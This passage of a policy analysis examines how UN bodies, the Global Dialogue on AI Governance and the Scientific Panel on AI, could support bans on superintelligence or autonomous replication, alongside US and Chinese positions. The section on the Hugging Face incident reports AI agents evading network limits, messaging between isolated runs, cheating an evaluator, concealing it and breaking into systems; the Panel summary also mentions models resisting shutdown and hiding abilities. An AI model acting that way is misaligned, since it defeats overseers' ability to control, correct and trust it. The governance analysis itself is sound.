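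Autonomous replication may be an easier subject, since no army benefits from software that escapes its control, although some might want the ability to release such software against an enemy. If the Geneva talks resume only in 2028, they will have lasted 14 years. A superintelligence ban that took as long would come too late. On the threefold yearly trend that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given capability would fall in that time by a factor of almost five million (3¹⁴).

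## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Governments can use the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to test an idea, such as a limit on autonomous replication, before anyone has drafted a text for the General Assembly to vote on. The Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting that the Assembly created in August 2025, and its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It cannot adopt anything, so its value to supporters of a ban depends on who hears a proposal there and what happens to it afterwards.

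### What the Dialogue is for

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly opened the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", in practice companies, universities, civil-society groups and international organisations. Participants from outside government need accreditation, and nobody may attend in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

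The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and build AI
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Dialogue aims to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides. A government could raise autonomous replication under the agenda item on human oversight, and superintelligence under the item on safe AI. But a ban on every model capable of replicating might conflict with the item on open models.

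The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year, takes place alongside another UN event, and alternates between Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. States do not vote on this summary, so a government can attend and disagree with all of it without taking on new commitments.

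### What negotiators took out

Some earlier drafts of the resolution would have given governments more to negotiate. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) that the zero draft of March 2025 already provided for a co-chairs' summary but also included a segment for heads of state and government.

The draft of 15 May went much further. It would have created a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly that met twice a year, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Whenever the Dialogue was due to meet in New York, its co-chairs would also have consulted on a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. The Plenary's tasks would have been modest, such as discussing the Panel's work and choosing the date of the next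 Dialogue. But the Assembly could later have given this standing body a harder task, such as drafting a limit on replication.

The UN General Assembly's second revised draft, of 4 June, contained neither idea and offered only a chapter on AI governance in a planned review of the Global Digital Compact. The third draft, of 24 June, brought back a separate text, this time a resolution on AI governance to precede the review. The fourth draft, of 17 July, called for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration that companies and civil-society groups could also endorse.

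Maritza Chan Valverde (2025), the Costa Rican ambassador who led the talks with a Spanish colleague, circulated the July text as the final draft. She placed it under a silence procedure, so it would count as agreed unless a state objected before 1 p.m. the next day. At least one government probably did object, because the resolution that the Assembly adopted in late August is weaker. It replaces negotiations on a declaration with "consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas".

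None of the drafts would have let the Dialogue ban anything, and even the declaration proposed in May would have been only an Assembly recommendation. But governments would have had to negotiate its wording line by line, so supporters of a limit could have proposed a sentence on loss of control and found out who wanted it removed. Consultations on priorities may never involve negotiating specific wording.

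Some campaigners also distrusted negotiations between governments. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital urged the Dialogue to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes" because it wanted other participants to have a real say. It also reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the June draft and that the group put member states first in AI governance. The campaigners' position is reasonable for a discussion forum, but states negotiate treaties, so a meeting designed to give companies and civil society an equal hearing is a poor place to draft one.

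### Geneva, July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is well above the 121 states that took part in the Assembly's February vote on the Panel's members, but at least 30 UN members sent no delegation. CADE counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Other totals range from 2,200, in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 4,200, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Some of these figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

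The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes this as participation "at the working level" and reports that she spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) refers to America's absence, which is literally wrong but fair as a comment on how little effort Washington put into the meeting. An adviser can report a proposal to the White House but is unlikely to have the authority to accept one.

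Tanner and colleagues do not name China's representative. They report that ten days after the Dialogue ended, China opened its own conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed this body in 2025 and plans to host it, so China does not depend on the Dialogue to pursue its ideas about AI governance.

The timetable left little time for bargaining. The two plenary segments reserved for governments lasted three and a half hours in total, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If all 163 delegations had spoken, each would have had about 77 seconds, which is enough to announce support for a ban but not to discuss what "superintelligence" means.

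The Dialogue also included four thematic discussions, held in parallel pairs. Opportunities ran alongside AI divides, and safety ran alongside human rights, so a delegation with only one AI specialist had to choose between the safety and human rights discussions. Those two received three hours each, while opportunities and AI divides received two each. No topic received more time than safety, though its session also covered the compatibility of different countries' approaches.

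### What the co-chairs recorded

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" identified by the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The first is that AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it well. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, and that closing them requires investment and cooperation. The third concerns human rights, especially the protection of children. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone and that the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

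The four paragraphs do not mention red lines, loss of control, superintelligence or replication, and they do not contain the word "safety". The co-chairs may have noted such concerns elsewhere in the summary, but they did not present them as points on which the meeting was converging.

| Thematic discussion | Scheduled time | What reached the areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | 2 hours | The first area |
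| AI divides | 2 hours | The second area |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatibility of approaches | 3 hours | Compatibility, in the fourth area |
| Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | 3 hours | Human rights and children, in the third area |

Human oversight, the subject closest to a limit on replication, is also missing. One likely reason is that governments had other priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in the six months of consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, likewise asked for financing and help with capacity in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

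The omission is still only weak evidence that governments oppose red lines, because co-chairs looking for convergence tend to leave out anything that a few important states dispute, even if many others support it. Red lines did come up in Geneva. According to the United Nations, Guterres made them the second point of his speech to the Dialogue, and eTrade for all reported that panellists wanted human rights principles turned into "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines". However, the panellists were talking about harms to people's rights, which is different from limiting AI systems' capabilities.

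### Participants' verdicts

Before the meeting, López said the process aimed to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. At a closed discussion later in July, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, several experts saw the Dialogue as a partial success, and more than one called it the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the way forward unclear.

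In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil-society coalitions praised the co-chairs and welcomed the Dialogue as a beginning. They complained that women and Indigenous Peoples were poorly represented and that non-governmental participants had few opportunities to engage directly with governments. They asked for help with visas, confirmation for people placed on the speakers' list, and two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

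The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Their examples included mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and AI that makes it substantially easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also listed AI that enables lethal force, much of which is military and so outside the Dialogue's scope. The coalitions described their list as illustrative, but it did not include superintelligence or autonomous replication, so limits on these two are not an obvious priority even among groups that want the UN to endorse red lines.

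Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, credited the organisers with consulting widely. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they argued that the Dialogue has no authority to turn its discussions into enforceable commitments. They wanted it to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented, and to set enforceable red lines for those harms.

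That is a sensible way to make progress on surveillance or deepfakes, but it would leave superintelligence under discussion indefinitely, because superintelligence does not exist and so has caused no harm that anyone could document.

### Taking a prohibition to the Dialogue

The Dialogue is mainly useful to sponsors of a ban because it gives them an audience. The 32 states that had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by late November could present a joint proposal there, invite others to sign it and learn which objections they need to answer. They would reach governments that rarely attend specialist meetings on AI safety, as well as the companies that would have to comply.

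The campaign against landmines is a precedent for this kind of coalition. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung described an event where it was used as an example of small and medium-sized states working with civil society. Those states agreed on a treaty in 1997, outside the UN's disarmament talks, which require consensus. The United States, China and Russia have never joined the treaty, so the example is more encouraging for a replication limit than for a ban on superintelligence.

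Sponsors could also present a replication limit as a form of capacity-building, the subject governments ranked first. Many countries would need trained staff and technical tools to enforce it, and offering to provide these would give developing countries a practical reason to support the limit. A superintelligence ban is harder to present this way because it would mainly require a few states to stop doing something.

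Support at the Dialogue is difficult to measure. Sponsors can count the governments that speak in favour or sign a statement, but without a vote they cannot tell whether the others are opposed, undecided or short of speaking time. The UN publishes searchable transcripts, but according to a notice on its *Thematic discussion 3*, speech-recognition software produced them and they are not official records. A government could easily back away from what it said in Geneva. Sponsors who want firmer evidence would need a signed declaration or a recorded vote in the Assembly.

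States would need a new mandate from the Assembly to negotiate a prohibition at the Dialogue. The mandate would have to authorise negotiations, specify who adopts the resulting text and allow far more than two days a year. For superintelligence, it would also have to lift the exclusion of military AI. The Assembly could do all this in one resolution, but the divided vote in November 2026 on a draft about supporting the Dialogue suggests that reopening the Dialogue's terms would be contentious. A separate negotiating committee seems better, because countries and campaigners could then continue to speak freely at the Dialogue.

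### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation (United Nations, 2026). The Panel will present its next annual report there. Unlike in Geneva, the co-chairs must also hold the consultations between governments on "common understandings" that survived the 2025 negotiations. These consultations offer supporters of either limit their best opportunity under the present mandate.

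A government could propose loss of control as one of the priority areas, with replication as an example. Agreement would give sponsors a basis for asking the Assembly to start negotiations, though it would not prohibit anything. Because the task is "to agree", a determined objector could probably keep the subject out or reduce it to a general phrase about safe AI. Superintelligence would be harder to include, since the United States already objects to a much weaker UN role.

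The understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The resolution schedules that review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues say it coincides with the May meeting. Governments would then have the summer to turn an understanding into a draft resolution.

The same review may decide whether the Dialogue continues. The Assembly described it as annual but set locations only for 2026 and 2027. Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. A proposal that needs several years of discussion therefore cannot rely on the Dialogue alone.

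## The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

Governments negotiating a limit on autonomous replication or superintelligence would need scientists to tell them what AI systems can do and how well developers can control them. The UN's Panel could do that work. Its members may describe a danger and the evidence for it, but the Assembly did not authorise them to recommend a ban.

### Members and mandate

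The Secretary-General invites applications through an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the UN General Assembly then appoints for three-year terms. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and excluded UN employees. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the first candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer.

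The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, according to the list in its preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the other countries have one. Eight members come from African countries, and others come from Russia, Iran and Israel. The members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who announced the Global Call.

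The Panel does not carry out its own experiments. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Panel can add thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. The co-chairs can discuss the Panel's work with the Assembly up to twice a year.

This mandate allows the Panel to provide much of what a treaty drafter would want from scientists. The Panel could compare the proposed compute ceilings of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations and explain which existing models each would have prevented. It could report that models above a certain size had passed every published test of replication. It could also make conditional statements, as climate scientists do when they calculate how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit without exceeding a temperature limit that governments have chosen. But it could not say that governments should adopt a particular ceiling, or any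 ceiling.

Someone may need to request such a comparison, because the Panel's listed topics for future briefs include the environment, child safety and governance instruments, but not red lines. The Panel offered in July to take on new tasks set by member states. An Assembly resolution asking for a brief on replication thresholds would be a modest request and would produce the kind of document the Global Call's organisers wanted from UN scientists.

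The Panel also separates describing from prescribing less strictly in practice than on paper. In the preliminary report, it wrote that the shift to AI agents "demands action". It wanted rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". The Panel did not propose a prohibition there, but a government sponsoring one could quote the passage.

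### The preliminary report

Ressa told reporters that the members first met in March 2026 and wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released it on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Overseers cannot reliably detect when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions. The Panel also warned that developers' increasing use of AI to write the code for new AI makes a loss of control more likely. Some forecasters expect this practice to speed up AI progress.

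The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely. If experts from 37 countries cannot guarantee control over today's agents, that condition has not been met. The Panel could report every year on whether it has, and few other bodies could do so with members from as many countries. But governments would fight much harder over the Panel's membership if its findings could lift a ban that was costing some companies billions of dollars.

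The Panel also doubted how well anyone can test AI models. Developers mostly design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Some companies restrict the release of models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

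The Panel also said, without calling it a recommendation, that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and not just the model. This would help answer whether a ban on capability should apply to a model with or without its safeguards. If a model's weights are public, inspectors would still have to test the model on its own, because anyone can remove its safeguards and, as the Panel noted, its developer has almost no means of preventing misuse after release.

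The Panel calls the central problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The dilemma is manageable for autonomous replication, because researchers can test the separate skills involved before any system spreads. It is much worse for superintelligence, because the only conclusive evidence that a company can build it would be the finished system. A ban on superintelligence would have to rest on trends and forecasts, which scientists disagree about most and which a report written by consensus is likely to treat most cautiously.

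### What the report leaves out

In a section on its mandate, the Panel said it had not covered military AI or autonomous weapons. It interpreted this exclusion to include military-related malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. A negotiator working on superintelligence would therefore need another source for what armed forces are building.

The main text never mentions self-replication, and it mentions superintelligence only once, in a list of terms that people have used for AI. The closest it comes to either subject is a forecast, with no date or probability, that self-improving agents may appear in the long term. The omission of replication is surprising because UK AISI had published its test results in December 2025, well before the Panel met.

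The preliminary report may omit autonomous replication because of how the members reached agreement. They wanted broad scientific consensus before they included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa called the report the floor of their concern and not the ceiling. The omission is therefore not evidence that the members think replication is unlikely or harmless. But a government proposing a treaty on replication cannot cite the preliminary report in support.

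The Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, which it did mainly where published studies conflict. For example, it cited an American study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. It did not record disagreements among its own members. According to a disclaimer, the report reflects a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

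Readers therefore can't tell whether a cautious sentence reflects weak evidence or disagreement among members. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, reduces this problem by attaching standard confidence levels to its main findings. A similar scale would be especially useful for a finding that a particular kind of AI is too dangerous to build, because opponents would look for any sign that the experts were divided.

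### The Hugging Face incident

Two weeks after the report came out, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to share, disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, the agents evaded limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that should have been isolated from each other. They also cheated an evaluator, attempted to conceal this, and broke into some of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

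OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It found evidence against its own agents only on 20 July. A treaty that only required developers to report such incidents would have achieved nothing before then, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

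The Panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. That was 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, which is very fast for a UN scientific body. The brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

Bengio named three conditions for a loss of control as the Panel defines it: an AI system must have a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with what people intend; it must be capable of pursuing that goal; and its environment must allow it to. He said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

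Of the two proposed limits, a ceiling on training compute would restrict capability, while a duty to secure models and servers against replication would make the environment less permissive. Neither would improve a system's goals, which depend on how developers train it. Training was also the Panel's gravest concern. The Panel thought the immediate lesson of the incident was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it also found that agents trained by today's methods may develop their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and cover up what they have done. Better security might not contain a more capable agent that understands the safeguards and plans around them.

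The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen, but it also declined to treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will keep control. Supporters of a ban can therefore cite the brief for how things could go wrong, and opponents can fairly point out that it contains no forecast. The incident is only indirect evidence about autonomous replication. The behaviours the Panel summarised do not include agents copying themselves to outside computers, although an agent that can break into another company's systems has one of the skills it would need.

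### From evidence to "collective security"

The brief's most politically useful remark is that AI safety may now be a question of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves. The Panel reasoned that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. This is a strong argument for sharing incident reports internationally, which a ban on superintelligence and limits on autonomous replication would both require.

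"Collective security" is also the UN's traditional term for a joint response to threats to peace. A sponsor could use it to argue that the Assembly should take up AI as a security question. But this framing would require a two-thirds majority and involve the Security Council's special role, so a sponsor without a large majority might prefer to leave the phrase out.

Journalists made the brief sound firmer than it was. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, AI safety "must no longer" be merely a question of corporate governance, but the Panel had only suggested that this may be changing. Global Issues headlined its article *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), although the Panel had issued no recommendations and only reviewed options from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity.

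The journalists had some excuse, because Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Readers will naturally take that as advice from the Panel, whatever its mandate. Governments that dislike a finding can also read such remarks as advice, and complain that the Panel has strayed into policy.

### The climate panel and the ozone panels

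Two older arrangements offer models for the scientific half of a prohibition. The first is the IPCC, which governments set up in 1988. Its authors assess published research, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors can reject changes that contradict the underlying science, but delegates can cut material they find inconvenient. When delegates approved a summary in 2014, for example, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the figures stayed in the full report.

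Government approval is slow and political, but delegates in climate negotiations cannot easily dismiss a sentence that their own governments approved. The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later.

The second model is the set of expert panels under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years using the panels' assessments. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every party after about six months, and no new ratification is needed.

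The parties used this procedure quickly. The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996. A compute ceiling needs a similar link between science and law, because better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit. But the four-year cycle would be far too slow. On the threefold yearly trend that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 81 (3⁴) between reviews. It would fall by a factor of about 1.7 during the six-month wait alone.

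Like the IPCC, the Panel assesses research without prescribing policy, but governments do not approve its text, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Bengio said in the United Nations' transcript that this separation was deliberate, because people who had seen the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the Panel to keep evidence apart from preferences. As a result, neither the US nor the Chinese government can delete a finding about its own companies. But neither has accepted such a finding, so each can treat the Panel's conclusions in treaty talks as the opinion of 40 individuals.

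At the same briefing, an AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without stopping it. Bengio answered that the Dialogue has the political mandate that the Panel lacks. Ressa likewise expected "the prescribing" to happen in Geneva the following week. However, the Dialogue can't adopt anything, and its co-chairs later did not list safety among the areas of convergence. The UN has separated scientific advice from political decisions, and for now no one has the job of turning that advice into decisions.

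### What the Panel lacks

The Montreal panels advise parties that have already agreed on controls, whereas the Panel has no treaty to serve. This is partly a matter of timing. The Montreal Protocol established its own review procedure, but the IPCC began work before there was a climate convention. The Panel could help governments decide whether to negotiate. If they agreed on a treaty, they could give the Panel a new mandate or create a separate technical body. A separate body seems better for superintelligence because it could examine military systems. That work would require staff with security clearance, which the Panel's 40 part-time volunteers from 37 countries are unlikely to have.

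A more immediate weakness is that the Panel has no right to examine AI models. Ozone scientists can measure chlorofluorocarbons in the open air, whichever factory made them, but only the developer and people it gives access can see how an unreleased model behaves. The Panel can compare published tests of replication, but if a company denied that its newest model could copy itself, the Panel could not check. Even its account of the Hugging Face incident depended on other people's investigations. The Assembly cannot fix this by amending the Panel's mandate, because access would require agreements with developers or laws in the countries where they are based.

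The Panel's funding is also uncertain. The Assembly provided secretariat support from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. The preliminary report credits Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, as donors without whose support the Panel could not have done its work. No technology company is on that list, which should ease earlier worries about corporate influence. But because the Panel depends on three governments and one foundation, it could lose much of its capacity after a change of government in one country. The Assembly may also revise the Panel's terms during the session that opens in September 2027, well before the first members complete their three years.

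### Overreach and the co-chairs' activism

The United States objected to the Panel as an overreach when it voted against the members in February 2026. As a claim about power, this is hard to sustain, because the Panel cannot inspect a data centre, license a model or require a government to answer its findings. The Panel's publications also offer little support for the American worry about authoritarian influence. Two of its members are Chinese and one is Russian, yet the Panel warned that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture". It also cited a 37-country study which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably.

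The objection is stronger if it concerns influence over the political agenda. The Panel described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuing talks between developers, governments and scientists. It may be right, but the claim comes from a UN body and is closer to policy advice than to a scientific finding. An American official who expected the UN to use the Panel to expand its own role could quote that sentence as evidence. The Panel would protect itself by describing several venues and leaving governments to choose.

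The co-chairs' support for the Global Call raises a different doubt. Ressa announced it and Bengio signed it some five months before the Assembly appointed them. If the Panel reports that AI has crossed a threshold, opponents of a ban will reply that two advocates of red lines led the work. Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa remain active in policy discussions outside the Panel and that scientists' voices matter there. Many climate scientists take the same view, but they do not usually chair an assessment of the evidence for a measure they have publicly demanded.

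Bengio's influence is visible in the preliminary report, which takes its account of the evidence dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report*, another assessment he led, and cites it several times. The Panel's first thematic brief concerned loss of control, a danger he has often warned about, although the Hugging Face incident would have been an obvious subject under any chair.

Still, the co-chairs published a report that omits replication and barely mentions superintelligence, so they are unlikely to have wanted to use the Panel to promote red lines. The other 38 members share responsibility for the text, and they come from countries that disagree about almost everything else in AI governance. Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Two people are therefore unlikely to be able to impose a conclusion, but they could still influence which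 questions the Panel studies first.

A brief on thresholds would test that influence more than anything the Panel has published so far. The resolution lets the Panel form working groups and elect up to three vice-chairs, so other members could lead the drafting while Bengio and Ressa stood aside. The Panel could also publish how many members agreed with each main finding. If 38 of the 40 agreed that no developer could control a certain kind of system, opponents of a ban would struggle to blame that finding on the co-chairs.

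## The objection that two states hold the frontier

If the United States and China agreed to stop building superintelligence, they could probably hold it off for a few years whatever other governments thought. If either refused, no majority in the General Assembly could make up for it. This suggests that campaigners for a UN ban are lobbying in the wrong place. The argument has four steps:

1. A ban works only if it binds everyone able to break it.
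2. Almost everyone able to break it is in the United States or China.
3. No universal body can bind either country without its consent.
4. The two countries must therefore make the agreement between themselves.

UN Secretary-General Guterres accepts part of this objection. In his speech to the Assembly in September 2026, he asked the United States and China for talks like those between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. But he also wants a UN framework, which would be secondary if the objection were right.

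### Whom a ban has to bind

A ban on superintelligence would need nearly every capable state to take part. One successful project could cause the harm the ban is meant to prevent, so a treaty that bound everyone except the United States might only delay superintelligence. Researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control such systems, but supporters of a ban want more than a delay.

States can hold another state back without its consent by refusing to sell it equipment. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened those limits, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nobody could easily do the same to the United States, because its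 companies design most of the leading AI chips. Export controls might therefore keep a weaker state from building superintelligence, but they are unlikely to stop the strongest one.

A limit on autonomous replication can help even if it doesn't bind every country, because each country that shuts down unauthorised copies leaves fewer places for them to run. The last place they can run could be a small country with cheap servers as easily as the United States or China.

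### How concentrated frontier AI is

The evidence that two countries dominate is strong. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on the top 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The data are incomplete because many owners do not disclose their machines, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion much. Almost all leading models also come from these two countries. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company.

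How long this would protect a ban covering only the United States and China depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the trend Scher and colleagues use, and the improvements reach everyone, a country with a fifth of America's computing power could train today's best American models in about a year and a half (log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5). All the countries outside the United States and China would need a little under two years if they pooled their machines, and one country with 1% of the total would need about four.

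These figures are rough. They leave out any new chips that the other countries buy, which would shorten the wait, and any slowdown in research under a ban, which would lengthen it. They are also based on today's models, and superintelligence might need far more compute. But they suggest that an agreement between the two countries would need more members within years rather than decades.

The chip supply is less concentrated in the United States and China than AI development is. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Japanese companies supply materials and equipment. None of these places leads in AI models, but American and Chinese developers would struggle to expand without them.

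### Why open models change the answer for replication

Frontier AI capabilities do not stay with a few companies for long after release. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that models with openly published weights, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. This is an average for general ability, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released.

Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. The company's co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council this in September, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. An attacker could have downloaded a similar model just as easily.

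The claim that almost everyone able to break a ban is in two countries is false for autonomous replication, or soon will be. Anyone with suitable hardware, in any country, can run a capable open model, and the May 2026 experiment suggests that some of these models may already be able to spread. The United States and China could restrict future releases, but they could not police every server running existing models.

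Superintelligence is different because somebody has to train it first. The four-month lag is how long developers of open models take to catch up with closed companies, and many of the strongest of these developers are Chinese. A ban that bound both the United States and China would stop most of them as well as the closed companies. People elsewhere could still train existing open models further, so the MIRI draft sets a separate ceiling on such training. But further training on a scale that might produce superintelligence would still take large numbers of scarce chips.

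### What the United States has said

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. Gulf News reported that he compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone with people who warn about climate change. He acknowledged that the technology brings challenges and promised that the Department of Justice would watch it. But his government would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

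Trump repeated the objection on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he opposed "globalist" regulation and anything else meant to control or stifle AI, and said the United States would not let it happen. He also called the technology almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling.

The next day, at the White House, he said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cited CBS News, reports that he described them as the only leading players. So he appears to object more to the UN as a regulator than to safeguards in general.

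A ban on superintelligence would be hard to fit into that opening. At the same press conference Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the talks with China, argued that day that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that thinks this way would find it much harder to halt development at the same point as its rival than to accept a limit on autonomous replication.

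### What China has said

China speaks more favorably of the UN. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the most representative forum for governing AI, and China has since voted for the Panel's members and for the Russian draft on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News. In Shenzhen he asked the United States to help ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

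China has also created its own forum. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hosts and in which the United States has no part. This is hard to reconcile with China's praise for the UN's universal membership. China can answer that the organisation will work alongside the UN, and a smaller body could well train officials or share tools faster than the Assembly could. But 29 countries are about 15% of the UN's membership, and without the United States, such a body could not establish a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

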